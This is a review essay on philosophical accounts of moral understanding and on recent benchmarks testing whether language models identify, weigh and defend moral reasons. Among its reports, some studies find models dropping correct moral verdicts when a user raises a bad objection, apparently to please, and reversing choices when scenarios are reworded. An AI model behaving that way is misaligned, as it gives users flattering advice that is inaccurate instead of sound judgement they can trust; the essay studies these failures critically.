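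People can still be right to rely on moral testimony. Children have to, and so do some adults. Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about a man called Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women he knows tell him that a man is sexist, Peter should believe them even if he can't see why. Hills would say that Peter does the sensible thing but falls short of an ideal.

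Hills values this ideal partly because someone with the six abilities can get later cases right, and partly because she thinks moral credit depends on a person's reasons for acting. She denies that a well-meaning shopkeeper's act has moral worth if he gives the right change because someone told him it was right. He did not choose the act for the reasons that make it right, whereas a virtuous person responds to those reasons directly.

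Hills agrees that people can learn moral reasons from others but denies that they can then act for those reasons. Howell (2012) disagrees in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, using the example of Sally and Bobby, who both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally does so because lying is wrong, which Howell counts as acting for the right reason. Jones and Schroeter (2014) also hold that people who learn moral reasons from others can act for those very reasons.

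The two sides partly disagree about what the right reason is. Sally acts on the fact that lying is wrong, while Hills wants people to act on whatever *makes* it wrong, such as the fact that it deceives someone who trusts them. If the priest had also told Sally this reason, it is less clear why she couldn't act on it. Hills would presumably answer that Sally can't yet see how the reason makes lying wrong. This answer is convincing if Sally can only repeat the priest's words, but less convincing once she has applied them to a few cases of her own.

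Hills also argues that people can understand without knowing. In one example, a school hands out history textbooks that are full of errors, but by luck one pupil gets the only accurate copy. The pupil reads that Stalin killed millions of people and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know it, because the pupil could easily have received an inaccurate book.

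Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, finds this verdict baffling. Riaz told similar stories to family and friends, all native speakers of Urdu, and they thought that a reader in the pupil's position has both knowledge and understanding. John Hawthorne reports a similar reaction to a story about six children who look up the capital of Austria, only one of them in an accurate book. When he asks which child knows the answer, people pick the one whose book said Vienna. This evidence is informal, but it is enough to make the textbook story a weak basis for separating understanding from knowledge. Pritchard's story of the boy and the fire chief is a better basis because it doesn't depend on luck.

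### An adviser that is always right

Howell asks what would be wrong with relying on an app called Google Morals, which gives the correct answer to any moral question. Suppose the assistant types in the story of the 50 note. Because the app is reliable, the assistant now knows that keeping the money is wrong. But when the next customer mistakes a 50 for a 5 and says "keep the change", the assistant has to consult the app again. Howell agrees with Hills that such a user often couldn't defend the belief or apply it to similar cases.

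The problem with relying on this moral adviser can't be just that such advisers are unreliable, since this one never makes mistakes. Howell also describes a person with amnesia who has forgotten all their values and learns that they used to think abortion was wrong. It would be strange for them to adopt the belief again on that basis, even though they have no reason to think their former self was lying. It wouldn't be strange for them to take their former self's word for their wife's name.

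Some ways of relying on an adviser seem worse than others. Howell sees little wrong with accepting an expert's word about whether an animal can suffer, even if that leads to a moral conclusion. Asking a priest how to weigh values you already hold is a little more troubling, and getting the values themselves from someone else is the most troubling.

Howell doubts, however, that the six abilities are what the user is missing, and two of his characters explain why:

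- **Urkel** knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether unnecessary pain is bad and whether it is right to hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. From the answers he can work out and justify everything else. He has all six abilities, yet he seems deficient.
- **Ursula** has no theories and can't follow sophisticated explanations, and she leaves it to others to say why her actions are right. But she reliably does the right thing, reacts with the right feelings and gives good advice. By Howell's count she lacks four of the abilities, yet she seems admirable.

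Howell concludes that the user's real problem is a lack of integration. In a good person, moral beliefs are connected to feelings, intuitions and motives, and each strengthens the others. An answer from the app comes without these connections. Hills replies that beliefs people reach for themselves can be just as isolated. Someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right but not care very much. A belief taken on trust may also fit well with a person's other beliefs, or become the first step towards a more integrated outlook.

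Of Howell's characters, Urkel is the most like a language model, which gets its values from its training text and from human raters and can then justify them at great length. But people also get most of their basic values from others, and Howell accepts that children begin by deferring to adults and can grow into good moral judges. If so, Urkel would have to be deficient because his values never became connected to anything else in him, not because they came from others. Those who think that connection consists of feeling and motivation will say that intellectual abilities could not supply it.

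### Whether a speaker can pass on understanding

In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues against Hills that testimony can pass on understanding as well as knowledge. In one of his examples, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent animals, because their lives are worth more than the pleasure he would get from eating them. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart, and Sascha immediately understands why it would be wrong.

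On Boyd's account, Sascha already grasped how his reasons supported a related conclusion, and Audrey's remark fit into that reasoning. Boyd calls such testimony "cooperative" because what the listener learns depends in significant part on what they already grasp. By contrast, someone who knows nothing about Frida Kahlo and hears that she died in 1954 depends almost entirely on the speaker. Even then the listener has to make sense of the words, so Boyd thinks no testimony is purely deferential.

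Boyd uses a second example to answer the objection that Audrey merely triggered an understanding that Sascha reached by himself. Sarah knows why it is wrong to hit her sister but has never considered that her brother can suffer too. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. Boyd says that if Sarah later stopped trusting her mother about morality, she would give up this belief and with it the understanding. So her mother's word supports the understanding as well as causing it.

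But this answer creates a problem for Boyd. If Sarah grasps that her brother feels pain as her sister does, she no longer needs her mother's word, so losing trust in her mother shouldn't shake the belief. If it would, perhaps she hasn't grasped the reason yet. The cuttlefish example is also a weaker challenge to Hills than it looks, because Audrey supplies a fact about animals, and Hills never objected to taking such facts on trust.

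Boyd and Hills disagree less than it first appears, since neither thinks a bare verdict can give the six abilities to someone who has nothing to connect it with. In a 2019 paper, Hills distinguishes two kinds of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony and gives the learner second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives first-hand knowledge. A good explanation of why it is wrong to keep the 45 would ideally give the learner first-hand knowledge.

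A language model learns about morality almost entirely from other people's words, but those words contain the same kind of reason in a vast number of different stories. Learning from them is more like practice than like hearing a verdict once. So even if testimony could never lead to understanding, that may not settle whether the model understands morality. Whether it can deal with a case that nobody has explained to it is more important than what it learned from.

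### Knowing right from wrong

Sliwa identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and sees no gap between understanding and knowledge. As Boyd explains, Sliwa thinks how much a person knows depends on how many possibilities they can rule out, so the same remark can teach one listener more than another.

Suppose a colleague says it is wrong to keep the 45 because the customer made a mistake. A new shop assistant may learn only that. A more experienced one can also rule out other explanations of why it is wrong, such as the large sum, the shop's policy or the customer's poor eyesight. On Sliwa's view, the experienced assistant understands better because they know more, and this requires no further mental state.

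Riaz defends a similar view using a scene from Jane Austen's *Emma*. At a picnic, Emma makes fun of Miss Bates for being dull. Mr Knightley tells Emma that this was wrong, because Miss Bates is poor, was once better off, and Emma mocked her in front of people who would follow Emma's example. For Riaz, Knightley's understanding consists in knowing that these facts made it wrong. In a philosophy seminar, Knightley might also have to know why such facts make an act wrong, but that would just be more knowledge.

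But someone could memorise all this knowledge. A new assistant could learn every mistaken explanation of why keeping the money is wrong, along with what is wrong with each, and still not know how to treat the next customer. Adding more facts to the list seems unlikely to help. Sliwa's best defence is probably to emphasise the word "ability". The assistant knows a lot about one case but lacks the ability to know right from wrong in others. This would bring Sliwa close to Hills, since both would then expect someone who understands morality to get new cases right, and not by luck.

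They would still disagree about whether the person also has to explain the answers. Sliwa describes Julie, an honest, caring and kind woman. Julie does the right thing because it strikes her as right, and it strikes her that way because she responds to the features of the situation that matter. But if you ask her to explain, she may shrug and say that it's just the right thing to do, or that it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding, and that Hills has confused understanding with being able to articulate it.

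Julie closely resembles Howell's Ursula. Howell thinks Ursula lacks understanding and concludes that understanding isn't all that matters, while Sliwa concludes from Julie's case that Hills has described understanding wrongly.

Hills could reply that the list of abilities applies only in the right circumstances, so it needn't exclude people who are shy or short of words. Besides, "it would be unkind not to help" is already a brief explanation. If Julie can also tell kindness from unkindness in unfamiliar situations, she has the fourth ability and at least part of the second. Hills could therefore say that Julie understands a good deal but would understand more if she could explain more. Hills could also point out that we want moral advisers who can explain their advice.

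The last reply is the weakest, because people often give moral guidance by example. Someone unsure how to treat a difficult relative could learn a lot from watching Julie. The reply about degrees is better, but anyone who gives it concedes most of Sliwa's point that understanding and articulating are different skills. A person can also be good at articulating but lack understanding, like a landlord who explains very well why it is wrong to take advantage of ignorance but fails to notice that he is doing it to his tenants.

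The second kind of case is the important one for language models because explaining is what they do best, the opposite of Julie. Dropping the demand for explanations therefore doesn't help show that they have moral understanding. It removes the evidence on which they look strongest and leaves open whether they reliably respond to what matters.

Sliwa also objects that Hills's abilities can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. Suppose the assistant has blurred vision for a week and has to trust strangers to count out the right change. The assistant could already explain why it is wrong to cheat a customer with poor sight, but seems to understand it better afterwards. Hills could answer that the week sharpened the assistant's abilities. For example, the assistant may now notice that it is unfair to hurry a customer who is struggling to count coins. The objection would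 be stronger if the assistant gave the same answers as before and still understood more. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that feeling is part of moral understanding. Sliwa's claim is weaker, because experience can be important for acquiring understanding even if there are other ways to acquire it.

### Applying both accounts to language models

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Hills co-supervised, Semler (2025) applied both accounts to language models and concluded that existing models did not have moral understanding on either account.

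Semler granted that models often seem to have all six abilities in Hills's account, but considered the appearance superficial, especially for the last three. Some of the evidence was about reasoning in general. Yang and colleagues found that models often failed to combine two facts, such as who sings "Superstition" and who that singer's mother is. Dziri and colleagues found that models' scores on multiplication fell from near-perfect to zero as the numbers got longer. The models seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as working out the last digit of the answer from only the last digits of the two numbers. Wang, Yue and Sun found that models often abandoned correct answers when a user raised an invalid objection.

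Hardly any of this evidence is about morality. Most people can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads, but they can see why the assistant should return the 45. It takes only one short inference to get from "the customer thinks it is a 5" to "the customer hasn't agreed to give up 45". To apply the arithmetic evidence to moral reasoning, Semler has to assume that a system that fails at such arithmetic isn't really reasoning about anything.

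Newer models have removed most of the support for this assumption. The results behind it came from models released up to 2024, and current ones routinely carry out long chains of dependent steps in mathematics and programming. Semler considered o1, a model OpenAI announced in September 2024 that works through a problem at length before it answers, but objected that OpenAI had disclosed too little about it and that independent studies had found weaknesses. For example, o1 planned better than earlier models but became less accurate on longer problems. Those objections were fair in January 2025, but we can't infer much from them about the models people use now.

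The finding about invalid objections is more relevant. Someone who understands why a verdict is right should be able to stick to it when faced with a bad argument. If a model answers that the assistant should return the money, then reverses its answer when the user replies that 45 is nothing to this customer, it is no longer taking into account what the customer agreed to. The cause might be weak reasoning, as Semler thinks, or raters might have rewarded the model for being agreeable. Either way, invalid objections remain a good test for current models, whatever the older ones scored.

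On Sliwa's account, Semler's evidence was thinner. It included a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues first released in 2020, with scenarios about justice, wellbeing, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. The models the researchers tested did badly, but they are now so old that their scores have almost no bearing on current models.

Good scores might not have persuaded Semler either. GPT-4 did well on the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to resolve moral dilemmas and pick out the most important considerations. Semler responded that GPT-4's training data might have contained similar reasoning, and that a model can list a moral reason without having used it to reach its answer. Both points are reasonable. But if only failures count as evidence about moral understanding, test scores alone can't decide the question, and the case against the models has to rest on something else.

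Semler offers two arguments that depend less on old scores. The first is that a chatbot trained on human ratings is really responding to what raters prefer. According to Semler, this always puts it in the position of a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for not telling the joke isn't a moral one.

This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy, because it infers what a model responds to now from how developers trained it. Children also learn from praise and scolding. Semler accepts the comparison but says that children later learn to reflect critically on moral principles, and that models trained on patterns and ratings don't seem able to learn this. Whether they can is partly an empirical question, and evidence from 2024 can't settle it for models trained in new ways since then.

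Semler also argues that current AI systems have no mental states at all. Knowing something normally requires believing it, so a system without beliefs would not qualify under Sliwa's account, however well it did on a benchmark. It would not qualify under Hills's account either, because Hills requires a judgement that the act is wrong as well as the six abilities. This is probably the strongest part of Semler's case, though it depends on a disputed view about what it takes to have a belief. Anyone who thinks language models do have beliefs, or something close enough, would still have to test whether they have the abilities that are hardest to fake, by giving current models unpublished stories like the one about the customer who mistakes a 50 for a 5 and says "keep the change".

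## Tests of whether language models identify and weigh moral reasons

A model that tells the shop assistant to return the 45 has given a good answer, regardless of how it reached that answer. Julia Haas and colleagues call this moral performance in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They define moral competence as giving good answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations, such as the customer's mistake. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that "you can perform well but not understand."

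The two terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used "competence" for what speakers know about their language and "performance" for how they use it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence they know how to form. Models can also perform below their ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that can't answer in the format a test requires but may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to different answers.

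Test scores can therefore understate or overstate a model's competence. Haas and colleagues worry mainly about scores that overstate it.

### Three obstacles

Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to measuring moral competence. One is the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from reproduced patterns. According to UAB Reporter, models have essentially memorised the internet, including the moral tests experts wrote for people and the commentary on them.

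Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, written so that a model can't answer them well by guessing what people want to hear. In one of their examples, a man's father donates sperm for the artificial insemination of the man's wife, so the man will raise his own half-sibling. The case resembles incest, which people nearly always condemn, so a model that relies on resemblance may condemn it too, even though no relatives have sex and everyone may have agreed.

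*Moral evaluations*, a set of teaching slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two versions of a similar case. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's knowledge and consent. In the other, he insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. The child would have the same biological parents in both versions, so a model that condemns both only because of the family relationship has missed the deception and the pressure on the wife.

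Another obstacle is that moral verdicts depend on many considerations at once, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Researchers have to vary both relevant and irrelevant details, because a model that always gave the same verdict would pass a test that changed only the day.

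The form of a question can affect a model's answer. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models also tend to answer "no" more often than "yes". Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether the assistant may keep the money and when asked whether the assistant has to return it.

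The remaining obstacle is pluralism, which commentators describe in two ways. In Freire and colleagues' summary, a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. UAB Reporter describes the problem as one of morality varying between cultures and areas of life, so that researchers can't grade answers by the same standard everywhere. Researchers can check for a stable perspective by asking a model related questions, but this can't establish whose norms they should grade by. To address the second problem, Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

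### Whether people like the advice

Much of the early evidence that models reason well about morality came from asking people to rate their answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed people moral evaluations written by a language model and by humans. Participants rated the model's evaluations more highly, especially when the wrongdoing directly harmed someone rather than just breaking a social convention. The model failed the other part of the test because participants could tell which evaluations came from a machine.

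Dillion and colleagues followed in 2025 with *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. May says that such studies, some of which compared models with the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, have led many researchers to credit models with moral expertise. He and his co-authors think this goes too far, because nobody has yet tested for the capacity that "expertise" implies.

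These ratings bear on one of the abilities Hills describes, explaining in one's own words why an act is right or wrong. They are reasonable evidence that models produce explanations people find helpful. But a rater who reads a single good answer to a dilemma can't tell whether the model's answer would have changed if the facts had been different.

The same problem affects a more informal test. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* suggests that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and invites readers to check by asking a model about their favourite dilemmas. Readers who try this will probably be impressed, but they would learn more by changing one detail of a dilemma and asking again.

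### Defending a verdict under questioning

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), the researchers questioned models about their arguments instead of asking the public to rate those arguments. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas without obvious answers and let each model reach its own verdict. Another model then identified the type of argument used and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, for example, a natural question would be how likely those consequences are. Two judge models scored the replies on whether the claims were reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

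Most models did well. GPT-5.4 failed on at least one criterion in only 1.0% of its scored defences, and six other models failed in 3.3 to 12.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 failed in more than half. Their defences rarely contained false or irrelevant claims. The judges mostly marked them down for insufficient support. Low-scoring replies also contained more words such as "might" and more expressions of self-doubt.

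This may not count against Claude, because someone who hears a good objection should sometimes qualify their claim. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one.

They conclude that the results refute a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, on which a system that merely reproduces patterns can't defend the steps of its argument when someone challenges them. The models clearly did defend theirs, but a good imitator of moral argument might do so too, because philosophers publish objections and replies as well as arguments. A useful control would be to ask models to defend verdicts they had rejected. If they defended these as well as their own, we could learn little from the quality of a defence about why a model reached its own verdict.

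### Noticing what matters

The story of the 50 note is an easy test in one respect, because almost every detail in it matters. Kilov and colleagues call this pre-highlighting. Test scenarios leave out irrelevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and often end with a choice between two options. In a real shop, the assistant would also be aware of the queue, the radio and the customer's football scarf, and might have to infer the customer's poor sight from how they held the note.

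Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see what difference this makes. In the first, they gave 12 scenarios from published research to six models and to members of the public. Both groups had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach an overall judgement, and list what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

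For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite unpublished stories to remove the loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12. The researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 new raters compared the answers.

The researchers used a statistical model that gives each system a score based on how often raters preferred it, with the public's score set at 0. A system with a score of *b* should win a share 1/(1 + e^(−*b*)) of its comparisons with the public. A score of 0.33 therefore means winning about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means about 41%. These are the scores for picking out the relevant features:

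| | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | No significant difference from people |
| o1 | 0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |

Four models beat people on the published scenarios, but none did on the new ones. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features in the new scenarios. No model did significantly worse than people at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. The models' weakness seems to have been in noticing what mattered rather than in explaining it.

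This result is important because Hills's six abilities largely assume that a person has already noticed the relevant reasons. For example, someone who concludes from a reason that an act is wrong must already be aware of that reason. Sliwa's Julie, who does the right thing because she responds to the features that matter, would be good at noticing and perhaps poor at Hills's six abilities. The three models that did worse than people were closer to being good at those abilities and poor at noticing.

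The new scenarios were both cluttered and unfamiliar, so the experiments don't show exactly why the models did worse on them. Models may have seen the published scenarios in training, which would have helped them whether or not the relevant facts stood out. Testing models on the new scenarios with and without the clutter would separate the two explanations.

The raters didn't prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's on any task. Philosophers may be no better than the public at these tasks, or the raters may not have been able to recognise a better moral analysis. If they couldn't, we also learn less from their preferences between models and people. The comparison with the public was demanding for the models, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer. The six models are now old, so the lasting finding is that a model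 can do well on tidy scenarios and worse on messy ones.

### Marking answers against a philosopher's list

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses marking schemes by professional philosophers to avoid relying on raters' overall impressions. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, a philosopher lists the points a good analysis should make and weights them by importance. A judge model checks an answer against each point. Suppose the scheme for the 50 note gave 3 marks for seeing that the customer never agreed to part with the money and 2 for seeing that the customer was badly placed to notice. An answer that made only the first point would score 60%.

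Strong models typically scored between 60% and 75% on the benchmark. In a post introducing it, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) wrote that models do not fundamentally understand the values people project onto them. The scores can't establish this, because a model may be aware of a point it leaves out of its answer.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, made this objection in June 2026. Lazar had also worked on Kilov and colleagues' more pessimistic study. A good answer to a dilemma selects and organises, so it shouldn't mention everything that could matter. The philosophers, on the other hand, had the task of writing a full list. Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas and had a judge model check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' lists:

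| | Philosophers' points captured by the model's own list (%) | Score for the model's ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The top three rows support Zhu and Lazar's objection. These models could identify many considerations that they didn't mention in their ordinary answers, so their scores on MoReBench underestimated what they could do.

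The bottom four rows make it harder to say what the lists measure. The small models in these rows, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, wrote much worse ordinary answers, but their lists captured nearly as many of the philosophers' points as the strongest models' lists did. Llama 3.1 8B's lists captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what matters. That may be right, since basic moral considerations are among the things people write about most. Another explanation is that a fairly generic list of considerations does well on any dilemma. Points such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" and "respects people's right to decide for themselves" apply to almost every case, and a generous judge might match them to many of a philosopher's more specific points.

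Marking a list written for one dilemma against the philosopher's list for another would show how well a list can score without addressing the dilemma it is marked on. If a list about organ donation captured 70% of the points about workplace gossip, a score of 85% would be much less impressive.

The measure also gives credit for relevant points but doesn't penalise irrelevant ones. A model could raise its score by listing everything that might matter, including irrelevant details such as the football scarf. The measure therefore doesn't test whether a model can separate relevant details from irrelevant ones, which the models tested by Kilov and colleagues had trouble doing.

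Zhu and Lazar also report that, in 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, models made 5,748 points that the philosophers didn't, while philosophers made 2,542 that the models didn't. But many of the models' extra points concerned the quality of the analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or distinguishing facts from assumptions. If we count only points about consequences, about duties, rights and autonomy, and about the obligations of particular roles, models made 1,448 and philosophers 1,330. This gap is much smaller, though the result still doesn't look like a failure by the models.

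Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that the philosophers' marking schemes were too strict. MoReBench told the philosophers to write points that most good answers would include, but some points required particular phrasing or combined several demands. When Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite the 44% of points that broke this rule, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

The rewritten test is fairer, but it barely distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0%, compared with 90.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Either very small models can now easily give a competent moral analysis of a tidy dilemma, or the rewriting removed what made the test hard.

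Of Hills's abilities, MoReBench tests whether a model can explain a moral claim and give the reasons for it, sometimes in unfamiliar cases. Zhu and Lazar think their results also show that models can weigh competing reasons. This is less convincing, because an answer can satisfy the judge by mentioning both sides of a conflict even if neither side affected the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

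### An unpleasant smell in the hallway

Gemma 3 4B's high score looks different beside its results in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant stories to moral questions, describing, for example, a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They removed anything that might bear on the moral question, such as a death in the family that could excuse someone from their usual duties.

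One set of questions came from Delphi's data about everyday situations. Unpleasant stories increased Gemma 3 4B's probability of calling someone's behaviour wrong by an average of 48 percentage points. Evidently, a description of a bad smell can affect a model's verdict even when the model can list almost everything relevant to a dilemma.

The researchers also used simple choices with one clearly better option, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver. When an unpleasant story came first, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the better option fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Much of this fall seems to have come from adding any story at all, because across the models unpleasant stories lowered that probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. In the everyday situations, by contrast, the story's emotional tone was what made Gemma harsher,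 since neutral stories did not have that effect.

Irrelevant details influence people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful around pleasant smells and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. If that doesn't show that people lack moral understanding, a model's sensitivity to distractions doesn't show that the model lacks it. But we would expect someone with moral understanding to recognise a distraction as irrelevant once it is pointed out. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not consistently help, and it made Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B more sensitive to them.

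The most revealing evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. After a story about an untidy roommate, it wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and that this might affect the decision. It was predicting what someone in that position would probably do. The story is relevant to that prediction, because people in a bad mood are less helpful. But the question was about what to do, so the model mistakenly used A's skill instead of C's.

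Three of the four models in the main experiments had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, consistently showed smaller effects, so the best current models may be much harder to distract.

### The same case in different words

Larger models also have trouble with irrelevant changes. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans tested the same nine models they had questioned about their arguments, this time by having each play an agent that had to make a decision. In one scenario, the agent notices a chemical leak but has been told to wait for a legal review. In another, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already said no because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial firm asks what the firm does with their data, and the agent has been told to send people a link instead of answering.

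The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario in different words but with the same morally relevant facts. They also raised the stakes in five steps and ran every combination 100 times. Both options in each scenario were defensible, so they scored only whether a model's choices were coherent.

In the largest shift, changing only the wording took Claude Sonnet 4.6 from almost never choosing an option to almost always choosing it, a difference of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

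Raising the stakes usually had a more sensible effect. Claude recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when it cost the elderly customer an insignificant amount, but 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. This is some evidence that Claude has another of the abilities Hills describes, reaching the right verdict when the reasons change. GPT-5.4 also recommended the plan less often as the price rose, but its rate went back up at the highest price.

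Libert and colleagues also changed the scenarios so that everyone involved wanted the same option and the instructions allowed it. In the original data scenario, Claude normally gave the customer the information. It often still did so in the changed version, where the firm's lawyers said its internal documents contained errors and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. Respect for the customer's wishes and for the truth would have been good reasons to answer in the original case, but both count against answering in the changed one. Claude behaved as if it had learned to give the information whether or not the reasons for doing so still applied.

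For each scenario, the researchers combined four results into a score between 0 and 1: whether rewording left the choice unchanged, whether raising the stakes shifted it in a consistent direction, whether the model made the same choice each time, and whether it chose the option everyone wanted. GPT-5.4, which defended its verdicts best under questioning, had the lowest average score, 0.53. A model can evidently be excellent at defending whatever it decides and still decide differently when the question is reworded.

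A high score doesn't prove good judgement, though. Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 in the chemical scenario, where several models did what the engineer on site asked however high the stakes were. Always doing what the engineer asks makes a model predictable, but it doesn't require the model to weigh anything. Low scores were also more likely because the researchers chose dilemmas in which either option was acceptable, so a small influence might change a model's choice. The 99-point shift is still hard to explain this way, because we wouldn't expect a model to be nearly certain of opposite answers in a close call.

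### Putting wrongs in order

Someone who weighs moral considerations should be able to put them in a rough order. If injuring someone is worse than desecrating a temple, and desecrating a temple is worse than betraying a friend, then injuring someone should be worse than betraying a friend. This property is called transitivity. If a judge accepts the first two comparisons but says betraying a friend is worse than injuring someone, no assignment of weights can produce those judgments.

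Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used transitivity as a minimal test of weighing. They took seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness, disloyalty and disrespect for authority, and wrote a question for each of the 21 pairs, asking which of two described wrongs was worse. They used six sets of examples, from the most serious to the mildest, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models. They measured the probability that the model's first word would pick each option, rather than collecting many answers.

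In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's preferences fitted a single ranking. The model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those. Wasson and colleagues describe this as partial and unstable structure.

That description is fair, but 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. Seven items allow 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) possible patterns of choices, but only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a ranking about once in 416 sets. So the models' choices had a good deal of structure, but Wasson and colleagues point out that a process with no moral content could also produce a consistent order.

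The stronger evidence against weighing comes from reversing the order of the two options. This changed the ranking, or the places where the ranking broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been as small as two neighbouring wrongs swapping places, but others were large. With one set of examples, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it second from the bottom when the researchers swapped the order within each pair.

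Averages hid these problems almost completely. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. A simple example shows how this can happen. These are the probabilities that a model picks the first wrong in each pair as the worse one:

| | Injury over desecration | Desecration over betrayal | Injury over betrayal |
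|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Both sets of preferences are circular, but in opposite directions. Averaging them produces a consistent ranking that the model never used. Researchers who report only average preferences could therefore credit a model with stable values that appear in none of its decisions.

Pluralism is at best a partial defence of the models. Haas and colleagues think a model that serves many different people should be able to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Such a model might follow different rankings on different occasions, and its overall probabilities would then be a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested for this, and only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any such mixture. In any case, no reasonable moral outlook makes the seriousness of an injury depend on whether it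 is mentioned first.

A better defence is that the models had to answer immediately. Wasson and colleagues could read the probabilities only if the models did not reason first, so they switched off reasoning where they could. People who had to choose at once might also contradict themselves, then correct the contradiction when given time. As Chomsky argued, poor performance under awkward conditions need not show a lack of competence. We don't yet know whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable, which matters because the strongest models now normally reason before they answer hard questions.

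Hills's list also doesn't include weighing as a separate ability. Her six abilities connect a verdict with the reason for it, and understanding the story of the 50 note takes little more than that because nearly all the reasons support the same verdict. In a real dilemma, someone could identify every reason correctly and still not know which should outweigh the others.

### Following an unfamiliar explanation

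None of these tests isolates the first ability on Hills's list, following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong. Researchers usually give a model a case and study what it writes, rather than teach it a new reason and study how it uses that reason.

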